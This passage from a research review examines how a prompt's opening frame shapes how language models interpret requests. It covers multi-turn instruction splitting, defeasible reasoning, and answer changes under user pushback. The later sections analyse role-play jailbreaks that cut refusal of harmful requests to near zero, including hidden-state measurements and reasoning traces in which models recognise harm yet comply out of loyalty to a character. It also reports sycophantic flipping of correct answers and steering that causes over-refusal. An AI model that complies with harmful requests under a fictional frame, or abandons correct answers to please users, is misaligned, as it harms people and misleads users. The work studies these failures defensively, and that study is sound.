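| Time horizon | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

On average, 28.6% of decisions changed, but paraphrases alone changed about 18%, so much of that average reflects general instability. Value frames had a clear additional effect, whereas vividness had none. However, the value frames were in the scenario and the others were in the options, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of a frame's type from any effect of its position in the prompt. Hwang and colleagues swapped the labels of the two options to cancel any preference for one label, but they didn't study the frame's position.

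In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) varied wording and position together. Gemma 4-e4b, a small model, read two notes that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" for a project management method. In the main comparison, one note was an official guideline and the other a recent team update. Each pair of answers appeared in four versions, with both orders of the notes and both ways of assigning the answers to them. Averaging over these versions cancels the model's preference for one of the words. In a pilot without this balancing, that preference created a false effect of 1.58 nats.

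The source had more influence than the order. Presenting an answer as the team update instead of the guideline multiplied its odds by about 8, while placing it first instead of second multiplied them by about 1.7. Across ten wordings of the notes, placing an answer first multiplied its odds by 1.4 to 5.9. The experiment used one model and only 13 pairs of words, all from project management. Each note also stated its recommendation plainly, so the experiment didn't test whether the opening affects how a model reads an ambiguous passage.

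### Position and refusal

If jailbreaks work because models keep their first reading of a prompt, a frame should have more effect before a harmful request than after it. Little published evidence covers how position affects refusal, and the most relevant experiments each test only part of this prediction.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers harmful requests whose purpose becomes clear only when a model combines pieces of a long text. GPT-oss-120b's safety score changed little when the researchers moved the pieces between the beginning, middle and end, so poor retrieval from the middle doesn't explain its failures. But the experiment moved parts of the request, not a frame that might change how the model interprets it.

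*The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested non-safety instructions about how to carry out a task by putting the same instructions in several places. Models followed them 26% of the time when they appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated them. The content of an instruction explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its placement did. The placements differed in authority and repetition as well as order, so the effect of placement isn't purely an effect of position.

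Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the position fixed and changed the wording of the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before a user's request. They tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe ones. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

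where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower $c$ means that the model is readier to refuse anything.

System prompts mainly changed $c$, which averaged 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering. All 13 models moved in that direction. For a model with the study's typical $d'$ of 2.35, lowering $c$ from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 73% to 81%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models more inclined to refuse without reliably improving their accuracy. The three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 of the requests each, so their results are less certain.

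## Experiments in which later turns contradict the first reading

In a conversation, a model has to reply to each turn before it sees the next. If it misreads the opening, its reply adds the misreading to the context, where it can influence every later reply. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by giving 15 models the same 600 instructions either all at once or in pieces, one piece per turn. On average, scores were 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces.

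### Instructions that arrive in pieces

One of the instructions is a school maths problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12. The last message contradicts the model's assumption that the snowballs last, but nothing the user said earlier.

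The other tasks were writing code, querying databases, issuing commands to software tools, describing tables and summarising documents. In most of them GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and wording it to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. A wrong early guess therefore did not in itself count against a model, since it could try again after each new piece.

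Splitting an instruction might also lose information. To check, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original scores, so most of the loss for these models comes from spreading the pieces over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) made the same comparison with 750 questions for systems that look up documents before answering. But for some of those systems, much of the loss appeared as soon as the question became a list of clues, before any conversation.

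Laban and colleagues split instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini one turn at a time. Both models did worse even when there were only two turns. But they did no worse when translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what the model has already written, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

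### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per model and divided the loss into two parts. If $S$ is the set of ten scores for one instruction, then

$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. $A$, which they call aptitude, is roughly how well the model does on a good run. $U$, or unreliability, is the distance between a good run and a bad one.

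They give an example in which a model's average falls from 90% to 60% on ten instructions. The model might solve six of them every time and never solve the other four, so that $A$ is 60 and $U$ is 0. Or it might solve nine of them on six or seven runs out of ten and never solve the last one, so that $A$ and $U$ are both 90. In the first case the model has lost the ability to do some of the tasks, while in the second it can still do nearly all of them but often fails to.

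The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, and the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. However, the definition of aptitude is generous. On tasks marked right or wrong, a model gets full marks for aptitude if it succeeds on about two runs in ten, so it can lose little aptitude and still fail most of the time.

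Minimizing the randomness in word choice for both the model and the simulated user didn't fix this. Unreliability was still about 30 points in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3 and 7 points when the whole instruction came at once. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Do models recover from a wrong turn?

Laban and colleagues conclude that when models take a wrong turn, "they get lost and do not recover". Their evidence comes from transcripts of coding and maths tasks, in which models averaged 30.9 when they first proposed a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The pattern generally held across models, but it's a correlation. A model that waits has also seen nearly all the information before it answers, and models may guess early on some problems because those problems look easier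 than they are.

The answers grew longer with each attempt, and by the end they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even the fully correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written in a single turn. The models seem to have patched their first attempt instead of starting again, which leaves material from the old reading in the new answer. Similarly, the readers who made the steak the subject of "fell" still believed that Harry had chewed it.

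Reasoning didn't protect the two models that used it, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their replies were on average 33% longer than those of the other models, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are behaving sensibly. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and users often dislike being asked many questions, so it's reasonable to guess what a typical user wants and offer a provisional answer. On this account, the problem is that the simulated users never say when the guess is wrong. They just supply the next piece of the request, and the model takes this as approval. A real user who wanted to know about melting snowballs would probably object to the answer "three hours".

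Liu and colleagues claim that better models can't solve the problem, because the user's messages leave out information that no amount of reasoning can recover. This is true early in a conversation but not at the end, when the model has all the information. Models given the same information in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. The remaining uncertainty is whether the user accepted the earlier answer, which a model could resolve by checking that answer against what the user has said.

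They also cite a "strikingly constant" loss of about 60% across models as evidence that scale doesn't help. In the original results, models kept roughly 60% of their score and lost about 40%. The loss was similar in large and small models.

In their own experiment, a second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request before the assistant saw it. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average on four tasks from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a system that stored and retrieved facts from earlier turns raised it only to 56.5%, so forgetting probably isn't the main cause. But the rewrite also removes the assistant's own earlier answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from their absence or from a better understanding of the user.

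### The effect of a model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of a clean start separately. They took finished conversations from the same six tasks, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. If models fail because they rely too heavily on their earlier answers, removing those answers should raise their scores sharply.

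Across 2,973 conversations, replacing the original replies raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set that controlled for length, the gain was 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 with one as long as the original replies, so the gain didn't come from shortening the conversation. A small average can include large gains and large losses, because an earlier reply may contain useful work as well as a mistake.

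Li and colleagues therefore replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by luck on any rerun. In a check with one model, Qwen3-14B, editing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation unedited. A single bad reply seems to harm the result in some conversations, while the rest seem to fail for other reasons.

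### Newer models

The loss persists in models released since the original study. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's mean score across coding, databases, tool commands and maths fell from 91.1% to 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces, below GPT-4o-mini's 53.6%. The paper gives the starting mean as 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 94.7% to 60.8% even with reasoning.

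Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on complete instructions and on the same instructions split into pieces across a conversation. In 977 of 2,989 pairs of a model and an instruction, the model succeeded with the complete instruction but failed with the pieces, or lost at least ten points on a task with graded scores. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task. Doing well on complete instructions didn't predict which models would still do well in conversation.

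Scores also fall in real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions that patients had asked, including their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. This decline is harder to interpret because follow-up questions may be more difficult, and they don't necessarily contradict anything earlier.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

Even a user who objects may not know what the model misunderstood. If someone booking a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records that the flight must leave before six, every flight it then proposes will be wrong. When the user rejects one, the assistant can't tell from that whether it misread the time, the price or something else.

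Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, treat this as a problem of inference. They keep a record of how the assistant interpreted each turn and ask what the user might really want, given that some of those interpretations could be mistaken. Let $\ell_i(x)$ be 1 if option $x$ meets the $i$th recorded requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is what the user wants. The probability that requirement $i$ is a misreading is then

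$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

In an invented example, the assistant has recorded that the user wants a non-stop flight before 6 p.m. for under $300. The user has rejected the only flight that meets all three requirements, and four others remain. If each recorded requirement has a 90% chance of being right, a flight's weight is the product of 0.9 for each requirement it meets and 0.1 for each one it breaks.

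| Remaining flight | Requirements broken | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, non-stop, $250 | Time | 0.081 |
| Evening, non-stop, $280 | Time | 0.081 |
| Evening, one stop, $200 | Time and non-stop | 0.009 |
| Morning, non-stop, $400 | Price | 0.081 |

The weights add up to 0.252, and flights that break the time requirement account for 0.171 of that. The probability that the assistant misread the time is therefore about 68%, compared with 32% for the price and 4% for the non-stop requirement. These probabilities add up to more than 100% because the assistant may have misread two requirements.

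In simulations with planted errors, this method ranked a misread requirement first in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. It requires a list of everything the user could want and a separate record of how the assistant understood each turn. It also requires the user to reject something, which Laban and colleagues' simulated users never do and a user who wanted the misreading to last would not do.

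### A conclusion overturned by an exception

In the experiments so far, the model fills a gap with a guess. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, study a cleaner case, where the text first justifies a conclusion and then takes the justification away. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible. This example follows one in the paper's appendix:

| New statement | Is Block A on the table? | Effect |
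|---|---|---|
| Heavy blocks are normally on the table, and Block A is heavy | Yes | |
| Block A is red | Yes | None |
| Block A is an exception to the rule about heavy blocks | No | Weakens |
| Block A is not shiny | No | None |

The first answer is correct when the model gives it. The exception overturns the conclusion without showing that any earlier statement was false, since heavy blocks are still normally on the table. The last statement sounds negative but is irrelevant to the question.

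DERELAB generates conversations like this automatically, with invented words such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw" so that models can't rely on facts they learned about real objects. A program works out the correct answer after every turn. The main test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. A third of the conversations use chains of 5 to 20 default rules like the one about heavy blocks. The others concern inheritance, in which subcategories have the properties of their category unless something blocks them.

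Sadhu and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on two kinds of turn that follow a "yes" from the model. In one, the new statement supports the conclusion, and in the other, the new statement undermines it. The difference in accuracy is the bias gap. A model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 1.

GPT-5.1 answered correctly on 97% of the supporting turns in the default-rule conversations but on 3.5% of the undermining ones. GPT-5-mini scored 87% and 20.3%. The table compares six of the tested configurations, and its middle column gives the share of conversations in which a model kept its initial answer even though the correct one had changed.

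| Model | Bias gap, default rules | Kept initial answer, default rules | Bias gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 43% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 0.67 | 2% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 48% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.01 | 3% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 19% | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 5% | 0.25 |

Reasoning almost eliminated the gap in Qwen3-32B. Comparing this model with and without reasoning is the fairest test because the model is otherwise the same. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was as large as the one Qwen3-32B showed without reasoning.

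In the default-rule conversations, the models also had to classify each statement as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the undermining statements as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion on only 20.3% of those turns. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 85.1% and 14.9%. These models seem to detect the contradiction without revising their reading.

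GPT-5-mini may also have been marked wrong for sensible "unknown" answers. The test allows "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no", and a statement can break a link in the middle of a chain without denying the conclusion. Suppose tools are generally metal, metal things are generally shiny, and one tool turns out not to be metal. "Unknown" is a sensible answer to whether that tool is shiny, but a scoring program that treats a broken chain as a "no" would mark it wrong. Sadhu and colleagues describe the models as still answering "yes". That is hard to reconcile with their other results for GPT-5-mini, because it hardly ever kept its initial answer and had no bias gap on inheritance. A count of its "unknown" answers would help to settle this. The case for a real failure to revise is stronger for GPT-5.1, which kept its initial answer in 43% of the relevant conversations.

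### Asking the questions in a different order

Sadhu and colleagues normally asked the models first whether the conclusion held and then how the new statement had affected it, but they also tried the reverse order. If a model recognises a weakening statement independently of its answer about the conclusion, the order shouldn't matter much.

The order of the questions mattered a lot. When the effect question came first, Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct "weakening" labels fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. Answers about the conclusion mostly got worse too, and Qwen's bias gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82. Another Gemma model's bias gap rose from zero to 0.26.

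Deciding whether the conclusion still holds apparently helps a model see what the new statement did. So a correct label in the original order doesn't prove that the model had noticed the contradiction before it was asked. The published comparison covers Gemma and Qwen models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini's labels also depend on the order.

### Dropping an answer that still holds

A model can also revise too much. Park and colleagues told ten open models to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody does. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. Every model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score, but the models often switch to another candidate.

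The table gives average accuracy on this task and three others. bAbI tests tracking of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference. "Stay" and "change" indicate whether the correct answer stays the same or changes after the withdrawal.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Stay | Change | Stay, with brief reasoning | Change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
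| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, models did worse when they should have kept their answer than when they should have changed it. bAbI showed the reverse, but only without reasoning. Individual models also differed widely from the averages on the priority task. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 17% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B kept it 91% of the time.

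The written reasoning in a few responses shows how the error arises. After the user withdrew one candidate's priority, these responses left that candidate out and compared only the other two candidates' scores. They treated the loss of a reason for choosing the candidate as a reason against choosing them. In Ding's correction experiment, a withdrawn statement still had some influence on the answer. Here the withdrawal has too much influence, because it removes a conclusion that has other support.

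Repeating the question may also have contributed to the drop. People who are asked the same question twice often infer that their first answer was wrong, and models may have learned this pattern from human text. Repeating the question without withdrawing anything would show how much of the drop this explains.

These results look like the opposite of DERELAB's, perhaps partly because Park and colleagues tell the model outright that something has changed, whereas DERELAB supplies a new fact and leaves the model to work out its consequences. If that's right, models tend to overreact to announced changes and underreact to implied ones. A misleading prompt is unlikely to announce that its frame was false, so underreaction is probably the greater risk there. But the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and nobody seems to have varied only how explicitly the change is stated.

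### Older values of the same variable

The simplest revision is to replace one value with another. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* used lists with 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "musical instrument", and assigned each category a new value up to 300 times. It then asked for either the first value or the latest. Both questions followed the same list, so the amount of text can't explain a difference in the results.

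With three values per category, models averaged about 94% accuracy both when asked for the first value and when asked for the latest. With 300 values per category, they got 25% of the first values right and 3% of the latest. When they missed the latest value, they gave an earlier value from the same category 56% of the time and almost never invented one.

Larger models were better at recalling the first value but no better at recalling the latest. The six reasoning models showed the same pattern. One of them, o1, ranked first of 39 on the first value and 35th on the latest. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the two almost equally well, so the imbalance isn't inevitable.

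These errors don't all come from an early commitment. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found, much as Guo and colleagues did, that when there were few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest update. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back, and a substantial share were among the first few values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, by contrast, found early values appearing as wrong answers even in short lists. But models in that study were still right about 94% of the time after two changes, so a single clear replacement is usually easy for them.

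### Giving way to pressure

Someone can also try to mislead a model after it has answered correctly, by objecting to the answer. An objection that gives a reason may justify changing the answer, but "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, so a model that was right should keep its answer.

In their 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and three others asked ten models classification questions, then had a simulated user challenge the answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

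SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Fanous and others, distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Three models, including GPT-4o, answered maths and medical questions and then faced rebuttals. They changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Most of the changes were improvements, but a model that agreed with every rebuttal would also improve whenever it started out wrong. The share of initially correct answers that a model keeps after a rebuttal is more informative. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

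Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, apply a similar distinction to what a model believes about its user. A user may change their mind because of new evidence, or because the model keeps nudging them. The benchmark has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations, in which human annotators scored the user's views after each one. If $b_t$ is the user's actual view after conversation $t$ and $\hat b_t$ is the model's estimate, the score for a change based on evidence is

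$$1-\frac{\|\hat b_t-b_t\|}{\|b_{t-1}-b_t\|}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A model that tracks the change exactly gets 1, and one that keeps the old view gets 0. If it moves the right distance in the wrong direction, it gets −1, so change for its own sake earns nothing.

Among seven models, again including GPT-4o, those that adapted most to the user resisted drift poorly, while those that stuck most closely to facts missed real changes of mind. This result concerns how a model understands someone else's beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model defends its own answer.

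### Why one rate of change isn't enough

If half the updates in a test call for a new answer and half don't, a perfect model changes its answer 50% of the time, but so does a model that changes its answer at random half the time. Any useful measure has to score the two kinds of update separately.

The formulas that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for refusals can do this. Let $H$ be the share of cases in which a model changes its answer when it should, and $F$ the share in which it changes when it shouldn't. Then $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two apart, and a lower $c$ means that it is readier to change in general. The priority task suits this calculation because every model began with the right answer. Using the ten-model averages as if they described one model gives:

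| | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 93.1% | 53.3% | 1.40 | −0.78 |
| With brief reasoning | 91.8% | 25.5% | 2.05 | −0.37 |

With reasoning, the models changed their answers less often but were better at judging when to change them. A count of changed answers would show only the first effect, so someone who wanted models to be more open to correction might wrongly conclude that reasoning had made them worse.

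DERELAB shows that a model that rarely changes its answer after irrelevant turns can still answer wrongly when a turn undermines a conclusion. On inheritance questions with branching categories, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer on fewer than 1% of the irrelevant turns, whereas Llama-3.1-8B did so on 36%. But in the default-rule conversations, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer on only 3.5% of the undermining turns. Negative wording can also mislead a model. When a conclusion had already been overturned, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 84% of further negative-sounding statements as weakening it, though they made no difference.

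How far a model should move also depends on how much evidence it already has. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin. An observer who starts with no preference and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give the next head a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give a 50% estimate of the chance of heads. After one more head, the first estimate should rise to 60% and the second only to 51%. The current answer is the same in both cases, but new evidence should change it much less in the second.

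One experiment gave nine open models 64 tosses, either written out in full or summarised as a count, then added new tosses to measure how far the models' estimates moved. An ideal observer would give the old evidence the weight of 64 new tosses in both versions. The models gave the full record a weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both versions.

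A model's resistance to new evidence can therefore depend on the wording of the old evidence. The model might keep its first answer longer, or change it sooner, if the prompt opens with a confident one-sentence summary of a case instead of the facts behind it, even if both openings lead to the same first answer.

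## Safety tests with role-play and fictional settings

In a role-play jailbreak, the frame is a character or a scene, and the harmful request is stated plainly within it. Prompts that disguise the request in figurative language pose a different problem, because the model first has to work out what the user wants. A model that complies with a role-play jailbreak may have failed in any of the three ways described earlier. It may have missed the conflict between the harmless-looking frame and the request, noticed the harm but kept treating the whole prompt as fiction, or read the request correctly and helped anyway.

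Chowdhury and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 920 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. They gave the models the requests both plainly and inside four role-play frames. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set. Inside the frames, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

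### Measuring harm at two places in the prompt

Refusal rates describe only the response, so to find out what the models still represented internally, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless request to match each harmful one in topic, grammatical form and type of output. They averaged the hidden states for each kind of request and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector, which they call the harmful-benign contrast, mainly reflects the difference that harm makes, because the paired requests match in most other respects.

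They measured it over the tokens of the request, and again over the formatting tokens that introduce the model's reply, which are the last ones it processes before it starts writing. Let $r$ be the contrast for plain requests and $\delta$ the contrast for the same requests inside a frame. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score at each place is

$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}=\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|r\|}\cos\theta$$

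where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A score near 1 means that the contrast is about as strong as usual in its usual direction, and a score near 0 means that little of it is left in that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, the contrast at the request kept 99% of its length and had a cosine of 0.81 with the original, for a score of 0.80. Where the answer begins, it kept only 29% of its length with a cosine of 0.47, for a score of roughly 0.14.

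Role-play can only reverse a refusal that would otherwise have happened, so Chowdhury and colleagues kept only the requests that a model refused when asked plainly. They then compared the requests it still refused inside a frame with those it no longer refused. The table gives the AdvBench results, with scores averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | Refusal, plain | Refusal, role-play | Score at request, refusal lost | Score at answer start, refusal lost | Score at answer start, refusal held |
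|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | No cases |

The score at the request was about the same whether a model gave up its refusal or kept it (0.74 to 0.83). Only the score at the start of the answer differed between the two groups. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. Some frames had only a few refusals to compare, but the difference remained when Chowdhury and colleagues excluded those frames and measured both groups against a common reference.

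These scores make the first failure, missing the harm altogether, an unlikely explanation for most cases. But they are less decisive than they look, because some of the framing text came after the request. In a causal model, later text can't alter the hidden states of earlier text, just as "ran" can't alter the states of "the deer", so that part of the framing couldn't have weakened the contrast at the request. The text before the request could have weakened it but mostly didn't.

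The later text also reduced refusals. A model can't interpret text before processing it, so early commitment to a reading explains at most part of the effect.

### The missing system message

For Llama and the two Qwen models, the original comparison changed the system message as well as the frame. The plain prompts began with a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts had none. Removing it might explain some of the drop in refusal.

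Gemma's prompt format doesn't accept system messages, so its plain and role-play prompts differed only in the frame. It still showed the same pattern as the other models. In a separate experiment on 457 of the request pairs, Chowdhury and colleagues treated the system message the same way throughout. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, refusal still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, while harmful compliance rose from 13.9% to 80.2%. The missing message therefore can't explain most of the change in behaviour, but only Gemma's internal measurements are free of this problem.

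The 80.2% is less certain than the fall in refusal. In the full version of that experiment, which added Qwen3, about 16% of the labels were marked as uncertain, and most of those were labels of harmful compliance. Gemma's 52.7% in the table is probably too low, because Gemma refused 98.8% of plain AdvBench requests in the same experiment when the labelling was more detailed.

### Restoring refusal

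If the weakened contrast helps cause compliance, restoring it should bring refusal back. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part, $r-\delta$, to the hidden states at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. At the best settings on AdvBench, Llama then refused every request it had previously stopped refusing, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of them, and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100%, depending on the frame. Qwen3's results varied much more, with refusals rising by 99.2 percentage points for one frame and 0.2 points for another.

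These are best-case results, because the researchers derived the repair from the same requests they tested it on and then picked the most effective layer and strength. They still show that the states just before the answer influence whether a model refuses.

In a related experiment on requests held back for testing, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the models' internal states at the start of the answer towards their average when one part of the frame was missing. This reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 percentage points across the four models. But it had a serious side effect, raising refusals of the harmless partner requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A model that has recovered the right reading of a prompt should refuse the harmful request and answer its harmless partner. The edit instead made these two models more likely to refuse any request, and there is little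 sign that it made Gemma's refusals more accurate.

### Is the refusal signal a decision?

In the earlier work that found harmfulness and refusal at different positions, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals do different things. They added a question to harmless requests, such as one about making a cake, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's hidden states in the direction associated with harmfulness changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No". The two directions overlap little geometrically, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

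The "No" answers are weaker evidence than the "Certainly" answers. When a reader of their online summary asked what counted as a refusal in this test, Zhao and colleagues replied that it was the word "No". If the refusal direction only makes words like "No" and "Sorry" more likely, the answer would have stayed "No" whether or not the model's judgment of the cake had changed. They accept that the direction works in this shallow way. So when a role-play frame weakens the refusal signal, the model may just have become less likely to open with an apology, without weighing the harm and deciding to go ahead.

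The harm signal is useful in individual cases as well as on average. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that checks whether a request's hidden state is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On persuasion prompts that had succeeded in getting harmful help from Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2's hidden states therefore often contained the information needed to recognise the harm, even though the model had complied.

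A model can recognise a harmful topic and still misread the prompt. A novelist and a poisoner might both ask about poison, and a model could register that topic strongly but wrongly conclude that the story makes a full answer safe. This would be the second failure, in which the model detects the harm but keeps the reading that the frame suggested. Measurements taken at the request can't distinguish it from the third failure, in which the model reads the situation correctly and complies anyway.

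### What the written reasoning contains

Reasoning models provide another kind of evidence because they write out some of the steps between the request and the response. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) examined this text in 400 role-play cases. They took 80 fictional characters from an existing collection that sorts characters into four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and matched each with harmful tasks suited to the character. They used a judge model, checked against human ratings, to label whether each response was harmful, whether the reasoning acknowledged a risk, and what justification it contained for going ahead.

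With villains, the reasoning acknowledged the risk in 54% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. Qin and colleagues say that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the reasoning identified the harm and then justified the response on moral grounds. Their detailed results don't support a figure that high. For Qwen3-32B, the reasoning gave a moral justification in 92% of cases but acknowledged a risk in only 66%. The model complied in 86% of cases, so its reasoning must have acknowledged a risk in a majority of the harmful responses, between about 60% and 77%.

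The types of justification help to separate the second failure from the third. A model that has mistaken a real request for harmless fiction would be expected to argue that nobody gets hurt because it's only a story. Qin and colleagues classify that argument as disregard of consequences, and it appeared in 3% to 8% of villain cases for the two Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.2. Moral justification, such as presenting faithfulness to the role as a duty, appeared in 90% to 94%. On this evidence, the models mostly recognised the harm and put the role first, much as GPT-5-mini in DERELAB labelled a statement as weakening a conclusion and then gave the wrong answer about that conclusion.

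Written reasoning isn't a direct record of the computation behind a response. A second judge that saw only the reasoning predicted whether the model would comply, with 93.5% agreement, so the reasoning is at least closely connected to the outcome. But a model might still produce the justification because it fits the character, which would make the justification another effect of the role-play rather than an explanation of it.

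Reasoning also did little to reduce harmful compliance in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-14B. With reasoning mode on, the model's rate of harmful compliance inside the frames fell from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and from 88.9% to 88.6% on HarmBench. Reasoning had raised scores on many garden-path sentences, where the difficulty was finding the right reading. If these models already recognise the harm, further reasoning about what the request means has less to correct.

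### Competing objectives

These results fit Wei and colleagues' suggestion that training to follow instructions can override training to refuse harmful requests. The model can read the whole prompt correctly and still give the harmful answer, because it follows the instruction to stay in character instead of refusing.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) study the same conflict in *Too Good to be Bad*, but they focus on how well models role-play. They hypothesize that safety training prevents models from playing villains convincingly, and their title describes the result as a failure. In Qin and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B acknowledged the risk in 93% of villain cases and rarely justified going ahead, but it mostly failed to stay in character.

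The character's moral level made a large difference. The table shows how often two models gave harmful help when a rewritten scene placed the request in front of a character. The plain rates follow from the differences Qin and colleagues report, and are high because the underlying requests already used persuasion.

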